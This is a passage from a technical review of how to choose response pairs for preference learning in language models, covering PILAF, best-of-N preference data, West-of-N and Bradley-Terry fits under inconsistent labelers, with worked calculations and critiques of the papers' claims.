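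At that point the labels limit accuracy, because halving the noise in a gradient typically takes four times as many labels. Shi and colleagues leave open whether uniform sampling does worse with noisy gradients. Their guarantee for the implied-reward mixture also requires randomly discarding some sharp-flat pairs whose implied reward gap exceeds 1. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a larger implied gap must be an error.

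Shi and colleagues ran simulations with 20 responses, normally distributed rewards and β = 3. Both mixtures reached a lower error than uniform sampling, whether the gradients were exact or noisy. When they removed one kind of pair at a time, the sharp-flat pairs mattered more, but these pairs gave no stable advantage without ordinary pairs.

### From a list of responses to a language model

A language model has far too many possible responses for uniform sampling to be useful. Shi and colleagues prove that a policy's loss is at most the average error in the reward difference between two responses, one drawn from the ideal policy and one from the current policy. They conclude that sampling should concentrate near these two policies, and replace the uniform distribution with the current policy.

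Their practical sharper version is proportional to the policy raised to the power 3/2, divided by the square root of the reference, and the flatter version is proportional to the square root of the policy times the square root of the reference. Written as tilts of the reference, these have temperatures 2β/3 and 2β, respectively. The table compares them with PILAF's.

| β | PILAF, sharper and flatter | Shi and colleagues, sharper and flatter |
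|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 and 0.111 | 0.067 and 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 and 1 | 0.33 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 and infinite | 0.67 and 2 |

The methods coincide at β = 0.5. At lower β, Shi and colleagues' two versions of the policy differ more than the slope correction requires. They multiply the odds of drawing a pair in a given order by e^(Δ/(2β)) instead of e^Δ. At β = 0.1 and a gap of Δ = 1, the factor is 148 instead of 2.7. The convergence proof therefore motivates the practical sampler but doesn't apply to it.

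Shi and colleagues tested it with a 7-billion-parameter model on Safe-RLHF prompts and a 3-billion-parameter model on Iterative-Prompt prompts. They trained the models with each method for three rounds, generating new responses in every round and using three random seeds in the later rounds. A reward model supplied the preferences and judged the final responses. The next table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the trained model beat the starting model.

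| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference | 73.3 | 79.0 |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3 | 83.5 |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference | 78.7 | 82.1 |
| Shi and colleagues' sampler | 80.7 | 84.4 |

The paper's headline gains of 7.4 and 5.4 percentage points are measured against sampling from the reference. The more relevant comparison here is with ordinary pairs from the current policy, where the gains are 2.4 and 0.9 points. The 0.9-point gain is within the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 1.7 points for the new sampler. After two rounds on Iterative-Prompt, pairing the current policy with the reference was still ahead, at 80.3% against 77.7%.

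The settings also depart from the theory. Shi and colleagues' approximate formula for the share of sharp-flat pairs gives about 96% for Safe-RLHF and 61% for Iterative-Prompt, but they used 70% and 100%. The Iterative-Prompt run therefore had no ordinary pairs, although in the simulations these had seemed necessary for a stable advantage. Shi and colleagues say they did not tune these settings extensively.

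The experiments also do not show how the sampler performs with noisy labels. For each pair, training used the exact preference probability computed from the reward model's scores, whereas a human labeler would have given a single choice.

The framework helps explain some existing methods. Pairing the current policy with the reference resembles using only sharp-flat pairs, as does comparing the best and worst of several responses. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers were able to leave out ordinary pairs because they treated the better-scoring response as the certain winner. This corresponds to an infinitely large reward gap, at which the formula assigns every comparison to sharp-flat pairs.

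### What PILAF guarantees

Feng and colleagues do not restrict the policy to a short list of responses. Their first theorem describes the direction of training. With the exact mixture,

gradient of the DPO loss = −(constant) × gradient of the objective + remainder.

Lowering the loss therefore raises the true KL-penalized objective, as long as the remainder is small. The remainder is at most a constant times the average squared error in reward differences. If rewards lie between −R and R, that constant contains the factor 0.1 × (1 + e^(2R)), which is 0.8 at R = 1 and about 2,200 at R = 5. The theorem is thus most informative for a policy whose implied reward is already nearly right, and less informative at the start of training, when a good update direction might matter most.

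The second result applies if some setting of the parameters reproduces the true reward exactly. Feng and colleagues show that, when the number of labels n is large, the covariance of the errors in the fitted parameters is at most a constant times Σ⁻¹/n. The matrix Σ measures how much the reward gradient varies between the ideal policy's responses to the same prompt.

The objective's curvature at its maximum is −Σ/β, which contains the same matrix Σ. Parameters with large errors therefore have little effect on the objective. When the two matrices cancel, the policy's loss is at most of order d/n, where d is the number of parameters.

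The constant in this rate depends on the problem, although Feng and colleagues describe the rate as independent of the problem's details. It contains the mixture's normalizers, which grow when rewards vary widely, and it depends on how far the current policy's predicted choice probabilities are from the true ones. The proof also computes Σ under the policy that generated the data and then states it under the ideal policy, so it appears to require the two policies to be close. For a large model, the bound is uninformative about the size of the loss, because d/n is about 50,000 with 8 billion parameters and 161,000 comparisons.

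### Balancing information is different from maximizing it

The theorem in the PILAF paper gives an upper limit for one sampler. It doesn't show that other samplers need more labels, although the abstract calls the method optimal from a statistical perspective. Feng and colleagues also derive a covariance formula for any way of choosing pairs, which allows a direct comparison. The following example is an original calculation from that formula.

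Suppose responses have d independent, normally distributed features. Only one of them affects the reward, but the developer must estimate a weight for each. The policy that generates the pairs is already the ideal one, and the reward has a standard deviation of 1 across its responses. The policy's expected loss is then the table entry divided by 4βn.

| Number of features | Ordinary pairs | Exact mixture |
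|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 21.0 | 22.3 |
| 10 | 59.5 | 74.4 |

The mixture is better than ordinary sampling with one or two features and worse with three or more. With ten, it needs 25% more labels to reach the same loss.

This happens because the mixture draws more pairs with nearly certain outcomes. Those pairs help measure the weight of the feature that determines the reward, since the two responses in each pair differ most in that feature. For a feature that doesn't affect the reward, a wide reward gap makes the label less informative without increasing the feature difference. The mixture spreads information evenly over all the weights but can provide less in total.

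The result depends on the spread of the rewards, and the two samplers become more alike as that spread shrinks. It also describes the limit in which training fits all the labels perfectly. A real training run takes a limited number of steps, so a better direction for each step may matter more than a smaller final variance. If so, the strongest theoretical reason to use PILAF is faster training, and any reduction in the number of labels needed would follow from that.

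### The version that runs on a language model

The exact method is impractical for long responses, so Feng and colleagues approximate it by dropping the normalizers and applying the tilt one token at a time.

The exact share of sharp-flat pairs to draw is Z₊Z₋/(1 + Z₊Z₋), where the normalizers Z₊ and Z₋ are the averages of e^r and e^(−r) over the policy's responses. PILAF replaces both averages with 1, so it draws sharp-flat pairs half the time. Feng and colleagues justify this by noting that e^r is close to 1 when β is small enough.

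That reasoning is doubtful at β = 0.1, the value they use. The average implied reward of a policy's responses is β times its KL divergence from the reference, and the trained policies ended with divergences of about 12 to 40. An average divergence of 25 gives an average implied reward of 2.5, and e^2.5 is about 12. Also, if e^r were close to 1 for every response, the sharper and flatter versions would hardly differ from the policy itself, and there would be little reason to use them.

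The approximation is less harmful than this suggests. Adding a constant to every implied reward leaves the product Z₊Z₋ unchanged, so only the spread of the rewards matters. If they are normally distributed with variance v, the exact share is e^v/(1 + e^v), which is 52% at v = 0.1 and 73% at v = 1. The product is never below 1, so the exact share is at least one half, and using one half can only underestimate it. PILAF therefore draws too few wide-gap pairs to cancel the slope, though the example above suggests this may not increase the final loss.

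For the token-level tilt, each model supplies its logits for the next token, and the developer combines them:

sharper: (1 + β) × policy logits − β × reference logits

flatter: (1 − β) × policy logits + β × reference logits.

At β = 0.1, the sharper version uses 1.1 times the policy's logits minus 0.1 times the reference's. This further raises the probability of tokens that training has already made more likely. It only approximates the whole-response tilt, because it rescales the probabilities at every token without accounting for how good the possible continuations are.

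Generating each response in a sharp-flat pair requires running both the policy and the reference model. PILAF mixes these pairs with ordinary ones, so it uses an average of three units of generation per comparison, compared with two for ordinary pairs alone, and needs the same number of labels. It cannot help in the first round of training, because the policy and the reference are still identical, which makes the sharper and flatter versions the same as the policy.

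Feng and colleagues also explain how to apply PILAF when a separate reward model supplies r and reinforcement learning trains the policy. Their theory for that case assumes training reaches the ideal tilted distribution exactly.

### Experiments with Llama-3.1-8B

Feng and colleagues trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B on the prompts in Anthropic HH. Instead of human labelers, they used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, to generate preferences according to the Bradley-Terry model. The reward model also scored the final policies on about 8,550 test prompts.

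The experiments tested two schedules. In iterative DPO, the developer generates and labels responses to all the prompts, trains on them, and repeats. The comparison covers the second round, and every method started from the same policy. In online DPO, the developer generates and labels new responses at every training step.

The baselines used ordinary pairs, pairs with one response from the policy and one from the reference, and pairs with the highest and lowest of eight responses by implied reward. The second baseline also used a modified loss that encourages exploration. The objective in the table is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence, and higher is better.

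| Schedule | Method | Reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Ordinary pairs | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Iterative | Best and worst of eight | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| Iterative | Policy and reference | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| Iterative | PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |
| Online | Ordinary pairs | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Online | Best and worst of eight | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
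| Online | Policy and reference | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.96 |
| Online | PILAF | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

(The reward and divergence reported for the online policy-and-reference method would give an objective of −8.07, so one of its three figures is probably a misprint. PILAF has the highest objective either way.)

PILAF achieved the highest reward and the highest objective under both the iterative and online schedules. Most of its improvement in the objective over ordinary pairs came from staying closer to the reference. In the iterative test, the objective improved by 1.38, with 1.02 from lower divergence and 0.36 from higher reward. In the online test, it improved by 0.69, with 0.61 from lower divergence and 0.08 from higher reward.

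In the iterative test, PILAF reached the baselines' final reward around halfway through training, and Feng and colleagues report a saving of about 40% in training time. They say this directly lowers labeling and computing costs. The labeling claim is less certain, because iterative DPO collects all the labels for a round before training on them. Stopping early saves labels only if the developer labels fewer prompts to begin with, which the experiment did not test. If PILAF needed 40% fewer comparisons but each took 1.5 times the usual computation to generate, the total computation for generation would fall by only 10%.

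In a further test, online training started from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset. PILAF ended with a reward of −3.54 and a divergence of 26.5, compared with −3.95 and 39.9 for ordinary pairs. This result is the clearest evidence that the method does more than speed up a run that was already going well. Feng and colleagues suggest that the wider range of responses helped the policy escape a poor starting point, but they did not test this explanation separately.

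These results have no error bars, so the online difference of 0.08 in reward may be due to chance. The differences in divergence are much larger and are in the same direction in all three comparisons with ordinary pairs. Feng and colleagues did not include Shi and colleagues' sampler as a baseline, saying that it has more settings to tune, so it is unclear whether the narrower separation between PILAF's two versions is an advantage at β = 0.1.

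### When the policy cannot represent the reward

The reward model that replaced the labelers suited the theory unusually well because its preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. People are inconsistent in ways that a reward difference may not capture. Feng and colleagues propose testing with human labelers and larger models next.

The assumption that the policy can reproduce the true reward may be more restrictive. DPO has no separate reward model, so a policy that cannot represent the ideal tilted distribution cannot represent the true reward either. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a problem in which a separate reward model could learn the true reward but the available policies cannot express it. Ordinary DPO and online DPO with the PILAF sampler both end at the reference policy, so neither improves on it. Fitting a reward model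 first and then optimizing it finds a better policy.

This does not contradict the gradient theorem, because the theorem's remainder depends on the squared reward error. In the constructed problem, that error does not shrink to zero however many labels the developer collects, so the remainder can cancel the useful part of the gradient. Choosing better pairs cannot correct this. The developer would need a more flexible policy or a separate reward model.

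## Preference data built from the best of N samples

PILAF has to combine two models' logits to make one response in a pair sharper than the other. A developer can get a similar contrast from ordinary samples by having a person or program pick the best of N candidates, then pairing it with a rejected response from the same batch. The rejected response is either chosen at random from the other candidates (best-versus-random) or the worst of them (best-versus-worst). With N = 2, both methods reduce to an ordinary comparison of two samples.

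### N as a temperature

Raising N makes the chosen response more likely to have a high reward, much as lowering a tilt temperature does. Suppose a model produces four responses, A, B, C and D, equally often, and their true rewards rise in that order. A selector that makes no mistakes chooses A or B only when all N draws are A or B, which happens with probability (1/2)^N.

The theory is simplest when the rejected response is a separate draw from the model, so the table makes that assumption. (All figures for the four-response example are original calculations.)

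| N | Draws where D is the chosen response | Draws that compare A with B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 68% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 99% | 0.0004% |

Selecting the best of N samples closely approximates sampling from a tilted distribution when no single response has much probability, as with long text. Let F(y) be the share of the model's draws that score no higher than y. Selection then multiplies the probability of y by about N × F(y)^(N − 1). This is a tilted distribution with reward log F(y) and temperature β = 1/(N − 1), so β is 1 for two candidates, 0.25 for five and 0.1 for eleven.

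The reward in this tilt depends only on a response's rank. If the four true rewards were 0, 1, 2 and 100 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the selector would make the same choices, so the developer would collect the same data.

### Which reward the fit recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what a Bradley-Terry fit learns from pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without assuming that a reward generated the choices. The answer is simple if the two responses in a pair are independent draws. Call their distributions p₊ (chosen) and p₋ (rejected). When y and y′ appear together, the odds that y is the chosen one are

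p₊(y) p₋(y′) : p₊(y′) p₋(y).

A Bradley-Terry model with reward log(p₊/p₋) gives exactly these odds, so with unlimited data the fit recovers that reward, up to a constant.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, by the same researchers, applies this result to best-of-N selection. When the rejected response is drawn separately, the fitted reward for a response y is the logarithm of the ratio of its best-of-N probability to its ordinary probability. This ratio is a sum of N products of powers of F(y) and F⁻(y), where F(y) is the share of draws that score no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the share that score strictly lower. Both shares rise with the true reward, so the fitted reward ranks all responses correctly for any N and any model generating the candidates.

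At N = 2, the selector chooses A, B, C and D in the ratio 1:3:5:7, and the recovered rewards are the logarithms of these numbers: 0, 1.10, 1.61 and 1.95. The selector always picks the best response in its batch, but the separate draw is sometimes better than the whole batch. As a result, the worse response is labeled the winner in 29% of comparisons at N = 2 and 3.5% at N = 8. The rate of these apparent mistakes determines the size of the gaps between recovered rewards. For example, D beats C in 58% of their comparisons at N = 2 and in 90% at N = 8.

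*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a correct ranking is sufficient for later optimization. A ranking is enough to pick the top-scoring response from a list, but a policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between rewards. Tilting the model by the recovered reward at temperature β gives approximately the distribution of the best of 1 + (N − 1)/β samples. At β = 0.1, this is the best of 31 when the data use N = 4 and the best of 151 when they use N = 16. A developer who raises N therefore has to raise β to keep the policy equally close to the reference.

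### Candidates from the same batch

In practice the rejected response comes from the same batch as the chosen one, so it is never better. D therefore wins every comparison with C, and widening the gap between their rewards always lowers the loss. No finite reward is optimal, so the result depends on whatever limits the reward model's size.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* shows that, for a reward model with a fixed size limit, the practical methods approach their independent counterparts as N grows. The average squared difference between the recovered gaps is at most a constant divided by N − 1 for best-versus-random and falls exponentially for best-versus-worst.

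The bound shrinks exponentially with N, but slowly for language models, because the rate depends on the probability of the single best or worst response, whichever is rarer. With four equally likely responses, each extra candidate multiplies the bound by 0.75. If the best response has a probability of one in a billion, the factor is almost exactly 1. The independent counterpart's gaps also grow with N, so at large N the size limit may determine the widest gaps more than the data do.

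### Margins grow in proportion to N

A wider gap in the recovered reward, or margin, makes a pair easier to rank, because a larger estimation error is then needed to reverse its order. The exact best-of-N probability is

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N = F(y)^N × (1 − (F⁻(y)/F(y))^N).

The bracket approaches 1 as N grows, so its logarithm stays bounded. The margin between a better response y and a worse one y′ is therefore

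N × log(F(y)/F(y′)) + a bounded remainder.

In the example, the margin between A and B rises from 1.10 at N = 2 to 5.54 at N = 8, and the margin between C and D rises from 0.34 to 2.24.

The margin grows more per extra candidate when a larger share of the model's draws have rewards between those of the two responses. The same share has less effect near the top of the reward distribution, because the growth depends on the ratio of the two responses' F values. F rises by 25 percentage points both from A to B and from C to D, but each extra candidate adds 0.69 to the margin between A and B and only 0.29 to the margin between C and D.

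This is a serious weakness when the policy will mostly produce good responses. The slope for two responses at the 98th and 99th percentiles is only 0.01, so their margin is 0.15 even at N = 16. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate batch of N, the margin gains a second term, which compares the shares of draws that score higher than each response. This raises the slope for the same two responses to 0.70.

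### Coverage of the other comparisons

Larger N also narrows the range of comparisons in the data. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with connectivity. For each pair of reward functions in the class, they average the squared difference between the two functions' predicted reward gaps over the training comparisons, then divide by the same average over the test comparisons. Connectivity is the smallest of these ratios. It plays much the same role as the data-coverage coefficient in two-stage sampling, except that low connectivity means poor coverage.

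*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* describes connectivity as exponentially small in N, but for a separately drawn rejected response, its theorem allows an exponential decline without proving one. The lower bound is proportional to p^N, where p is the probability of the rarest response. The upper bound is proportional to a^N + a, where a is the share of draws below some chosen reward. Since a doesn't change with N, the upper bound doesn't approach zero as N grows.

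Let h be the difference between two candidate reward functions. When the chosen and rejected responses are independent, the average of (h(chosen) − h(rejected))² is at least the variance of h over the rejected responses. For two ordinary draws from the model, the average squared difference in h is twice that variance. Connectivity therefore never falls below one half if the test compares ordinary draws and ties are negligible.

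An exponential decline does occur when the rejected response is the worst of its own batch. Almost every comparison is then between A and D, so few show where B and C rank. The table gives the connectivity when the four rewards are unrestricted and the test compares all pairs equally often.

| N | Rejected response is a separate draw | Rejected response is the worst of a separate batch |
|---|---|---|
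| 2 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.015 |

Connectivity measures which responses are compared, but not how much each outcome reveals. With separate draws, A and B keep appearing as rejected responses at any N, but the data don't show which is better until one of them wins a comparison. That happens only once in 2^N comparisons, which is once in 4 at N = 2 and once in 256 at N = 8. Such a win is much stronger evidence at larger N, because the winner is B three times out of four at N = 2 and 255 times out of 256 at N = 8.

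Pukdee and colleagues also varied the temperature directly. They drew rejected responses in proportion to exp(α × reward), with α from −16 to 16, which corresponds to tilt temperatures down to 1/16 towards either high or low rewards. They kept the target reward fixed, so the distribution of chosen responses had to be exp(reward) times the rejected one and shifted in the same direction. Both extremes gave low connectivity and poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. Very narrow sampling also did badly in the quadratic example.

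Their test on real data is less conclusive. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and responses.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
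| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-related datasets despite its smaller margins, which suggests that connectivity matters. But PKU-SafeRLHF did about as well as Anthropic HH with a quarter of the connectivity. The datasets also differ in their prompts and labelers, so four results are too few to isolate the effect of either margins or connectivity.

### The accuracy bound

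*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* combines the two effects in a lower bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the fitted reward ranks correctly. For a separately drawn rejected response and any threshold k > 0, with high probability,

accuracy ≥ Pr(|log(F(y)/F(y′))| ≥ k + M/N) − D × Comp / (N² k² λ).

The probability is the share of test pairs whose ranks are far enough apart to give a margin of at least Nk. The subtracted term limits how often the estimation error can exceed that margin. λ is the connectivity, and M and D are constants. Comp measures how hard the class of reward functions is to learn and typically falls as 1/√n with n comparisons. Increasing N helps through the N² factor but hurts if it lowers λ.

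The researchers conclude that a developer with few labels should use a large N, while one with many labels should use a small N and generate samples for more comparisons instead.

The bound supports this advice less than its form suggests, because Comp also depends on N. Comp contains the factor 1/(σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B))), where B limits the size of the rewards and must be large enough for the class to contain the recovered reward. In the four-response example, the gap between A and D is 1.95 at N = 2 and 10.98 at N = 8, so the factor is at least 9 at N = 2 and at least 59,000 at N = 8. Because N² grows only 16-fold, the subtracted term gets hundreds of times larger, and the bound shows no benefit from N = 8 in this example. The case for a large N when labels are scarce rests mainly on experiments.

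### How larger N performed

The synthetic experiment used 16 prompts, each with the same 16 equally likely responses, and a small neural network as the reward model. The rejected response was a separate draw. With few comparisons, larger N gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more, N = 2 was at least as accurate as every larger N, and at 131,072 its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of N = 8.

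The researchers attribute the reversal to lost connectivity. But connectivity can't fall below one half in this setting, so a more likely cause seems to be that poor responses rarely win. At 131,072 comparisons, each prompt has about 8,192. A prompt's four worst responses together win about 512 of these at N = 2, but only one in 65,536 comparisons at N = 8. For most prompts, the data at N = 8 therefore contain no direct evidence of how the worst four rank. This explains only part of the 10 points, because pairs within the worst four make up just 6 of a prompt's 120 pairs, or 5% of the accuracy test. Slightly better responses also win rarely at N = 8, which may explain some of the rest.

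The second experiment used UltraFeedback prompts and responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, picked the best candidate and supplied the test labels. Larger N again improved accuracy when there were few comparisons. With best-versus-random pairs, 2,048 comparisons at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 at N = 2, but the N = 2 data required half as many generated responses (16,384 instead of 32,768).

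Smaller values of N caught up as the data grew but never did better. The researchers suggest that connectivity may matter less because the test pairs were not spread evenly over all responses. Another possible reason is that the reward model was a linear function of a frozen language model's features, so comparisons among good responses could also improve its ranking of poor ones.

Pairing the best sample with the worst did better than pairing it with a random one when there were few comparisons, and about as well when there were many. The same broad pattern held for three other generating models, with more variation when there were few comparisons.

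Picking the best of N candidates in a knockout tournament takes N − 1 pairwise comparisons, or 15 for N = 16. The paper gives an upper bound of log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. At 15 comparisons each, the 2,048 training pairs for N = 16 would take 30,720 judgements, against 8,192 for the N = 2 data. N = 16 therefore saves labeling effort only if a labeler can pick the best candidate in less time than four pairwise comparisons take. That may be possible with images, as the researchers suggest, but it is harder to believe for long answers.

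### Changing which candidates the model produces

A developer can also change the distribution of candidates while keeping N fixed. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* recommends making responses more likely if they fall between the ones the reward model will need to distinguish. For safety, these are mediocre responses, which lie between harmful and acceptable ones, and for reasoning they are answers that are nearly correct.

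The researchers tested this with N = 4, using best-versus-random pairs and 512 comparisons per dataset, and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. They took one band of responses spanning 30 percentiles of reward and either raised its share of candidates from 30% to about 68% or lowered it to about 8%.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses gave the clearest improvement, and removing them reduced accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, removing responses from the middle band of scores helped. On UltraFeedback, adding responses from several bands between the lower middle and the top reduced accuracy, and removing responses from that region helped.

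Adding more of the highest-scoring responses lowered accuracy on all three datasets, and on the safety data the drop was substantial. A developer who switches to a better generator, or samples more greedily for reward, could therefore get a less accurate reward model.

The evidence for between-mass as a guide is more mixed. The safety result matches the prediction. For mathematics, removing responses in the middle band worked better, although the advice to add nearly correct answers might have suggested adding them. The researchers explain that the original candidates were already strong, with scores concentrated near those of the correct test answers, so the middle of the candidates' score distribution was not the middle of the relevant range. This is plausible, but it means that a developer has to compare the candidates' scores with those of the test responses before applying the principle.

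The mathematics test also used only pairs in which the correct answer scored at least 2 points higher than the incorrect one, because the scoring model often scored wrong answers higher. The result therefore provides little evidence about pairs that the model ranks incorrectly.

### West-of-N and an imperfect selector

The theory above assumes that the selector always identifies the best candidate. An earlier method, *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024), could not rely on that assumption. It trains a preference model on human comparisons, uses that model to pick the best and worst of N new responses, and adds these pairs to the training data for a reward model without a person checking the new labels.

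Their main test used Reddit posts with summaries and an 11-billion-parameter model. They trained the selector on half of the human comparisons and applied it to 64 summaries of each remaining post. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences. It also shows how often the reward model's top-ranked summary out of 64 beat a single summary from the starting model, according to a separately trained judge.

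| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human comparisons | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus pairs of two random samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best-versus-random pairs | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best-versus-worst pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% |

When each pair consists of two random samples, many pairs are close, and the selector's labeling mistakes cancel any benefit from the extra data. The best and worst of 64 samples are usually far apart, so the selector labels them more reliably. Best-versus-random pairs fall in between. They lowered accuracy when the selector made mistakes, but with an error-free selector they did about as well as best-versus-worst pairs once there were many comparisons. The choice of rejected response therefore seems to matter more when the selector makes mistakes.

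The gain was similar to that from adding the other half of the human comparisons. Pace and colleagues attribute part of it to the new pairs coming from the model whose responses the reward model would later score. The human comparisons included many responses that this model would rarely produce. Repeating the procedure after reinforcement learning reduced the accuracy gain on human preferences but further improved the quality of the top-ranked summaries.

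Pace and colleagues also prove that if the selector's preference probabilities are within ε of the true ones for every pair, the chance that a best-versus-worst label is correct approaches at least 1 − 2ε as N grows. The proof assumes that some pair has a nearly certain true winner. The guarantee is useful only for a good selector, since at ε = 0.25 it falls to 50%, the same as a coin toss. Bounding the error on every pair also rules out, by assumption, the main danger of a large N, which is that the selector may be badly wrong about a few unusual responses and pick those. They raise this possibility but saw no decline up to N = 64.

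### What selection errors would do to the recovered reward

The effect of errors depends on how they arise. The following original calculations extend the four-response example, with true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a label-noise scale of s = 1.

Suppose a person looks at all N candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/s), the natural extension of the Bradley-Terry model. As N grows, the distribution of the chosen response approaches the model's distribution tilted at β = s, so the selector picks D at most 64% of the time, however many candidates there are. If the rejected response is drawn separately, the recovered reward approaches r/s. The margins therefore stop growing with N, and adding candidates beyond a certain point would bring little benefit. But the margins reflect the true sizes of the reward differences, which they don't with an error-free selector.

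In a knockout tournament with a new noisy judgement in each match, the selector picks D 68% of the time at N = 8 and 80% at N = 16, compared with 90% and 99% without noise. Concentration on D increases more slowly with noise, but it still increases with N because each round gives the better response another chance to win.

If an automatic scorer always gives the same response the same score, the theory applies to the scorer's ranking instead of the true one. The fit recovers that ranking, including its mistakes, and more comparisons from the same scorer would reproduce those mistakes more precisely instead of averaging them out. A larger N widens the margins by which the reward model prefers responses that the scorer overrates. West-of-N mixes its automatic labels with an equal number of human comparisons, which may limit this problem where the human data cover the overrated responses.

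## When no reward function fits the preferences exactly

If labelers want different things, there may be no Bradley-Terry scores that reproduce their choices. Fitting still produces a reward model, but that model depends on which responses the developer sampled, even with unlimited labels.

### Three responses whose order changes with temperature

Suppose 60% of labelers rank three responses in the order A, B, C. Another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 10% rank them C, B, A. Each labeler is perfectly consistent. A randomly chosen labeler prefers A to B 60% of the time, B to C 90% of the time and A to C 60% of the time. (All figures for this example are original calculations.)

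No set of Bradley-Terry scores gives all three of these rates. If A beats B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) and B beats C 90% of the time (odds of 9), the odds multiply to 13.5 for A over C. A would then beat C 93% of the time, not 60%.

Suppose A and B each make up a share a of the samples, C makes up a share c, and the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. Pairs of A and B then have frequency 2a², and pairs of A and C and of B and C each have frequency 2ac. The derivative of the average log-likelihood with respect to a response's reward is a sum over the pairs that contain that response. Each pair contributes its frequency times the response's observed win rate minus its fitted win rate in that pair.

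To find where the order flips, suppose A and B have equal rewards. Their fitted win rate against each other is 50%, and both have the same fitted win rate q against C. The derivatives are

for r(A): 2a²(0.6 − 0.5) + 2ac(0.6 − q)

for r(B): 2a²(0.4 − 0.5) + 2ac(0.9 − q).

Equal rewards are the best fit only if both derivatives are zero. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.4a² − 0.6ac = 0, so a = 1.5c. Since 2a + c = 1, C's share must be one quarter. If C's share is larger, raising B's reward relative to A's improves the likelihood, so the fit ranks B first, and if it is smaller, the fit ranks A first.

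Changing the tilt temperature β can move C's share across this threshold. Suppose the reference produces the three responses equally often, and the developer tilts it by an earlier score that is one unit higher for A and B than for C. C's share is then 1/(1 + 2e^(1/β)), which equals one quarter when e^(1/β) = 1.5, or β ≈ 2.47.

| Sampling temperature β | Share of C | Fitted r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
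| ∞ (the reference) | 33% | −0.15 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.07 |
| 2.47 | 25% | 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.31 |
| near 0 | near 0% | 0.41 |

Optimization magnifies these gaps. If we tilt the reference at β = 0.1 using the reward fitted to reference samples, the resulting policy produces B about four times as often as A. If we instead use the reward fitted to samples drawn at β = 0.5, the policy produces A about 21 times as often as B.

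### Why the fit depends on the sampling distribution

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that this dependence is general. They consider pairs whose two responses come independently from the same distribution π. With unlimited labels, the best Bradley-Terry fit satisfies

true win rate of y against π = fitted win rate of y against π

for every response y that π can produce. The fit gets each response's average result right, but it can get individual pairs wrong.

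A higher score always means a higher fitted win rate against π, so the fit ranks responses by their true average win rate against the responses the developer sampled. Voting theorists call this average the Borda count. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with an earlier version of the ranking result, for uniformly drawn pairs. In the example, A's average win rate minus B's is 0.1 − 0.4c, so the threshold is one quarter regardless of how the other samples are split between A and B.

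Munos and colleagues proved that if the best fit under π gives the wrong win rate for any pair of sampled responses, some other distribution over the same responses gives a different reward. The proof starts with a response y whose fitted win rate against y′ is wrong. Making y′ more common in the samples changes the true and fitted average win rates of y by different amounts. These averages were equal under π, so the old reward no longer satisfies the condition above, and the new best fit must differ from it.

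Pukdee and colleagues cover any rule for choosing pairs. They show that the fit minimizes the KL divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities, averaged over pairs according to how often the data compare them. If some reward fits exactly, it brings the divergence to zero on every compared pair, and the frequencies stop mattering. (Data built from the best of N samples also give a reward that changes with N, but there the selection rule itself changes the choice probabilities.)

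### Why more labels do not help

With 100 comparisons drawn uniformly from the three pairs, the fit puts B above A about 69% of the time. This rises to about 94% with 1,000 comparisons and almost 100% with 10,000. More labels reduce the variance between repeated fits, but here the fits converge on an order that a different sampling temperature would reverse. Held-out comparisons drawn in the same way wouldn't reveal the problem, because no other scores would predict them better on average.

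Whether ranking B first is a mistake depends on how the developer will use the reward. B wins 60% of the time against a random reference output and A wins 57%, counting a tie as half a win. But a policy at a low temperature will rarely produce C, so the relevant comparison is between A and B directly, which A wins.

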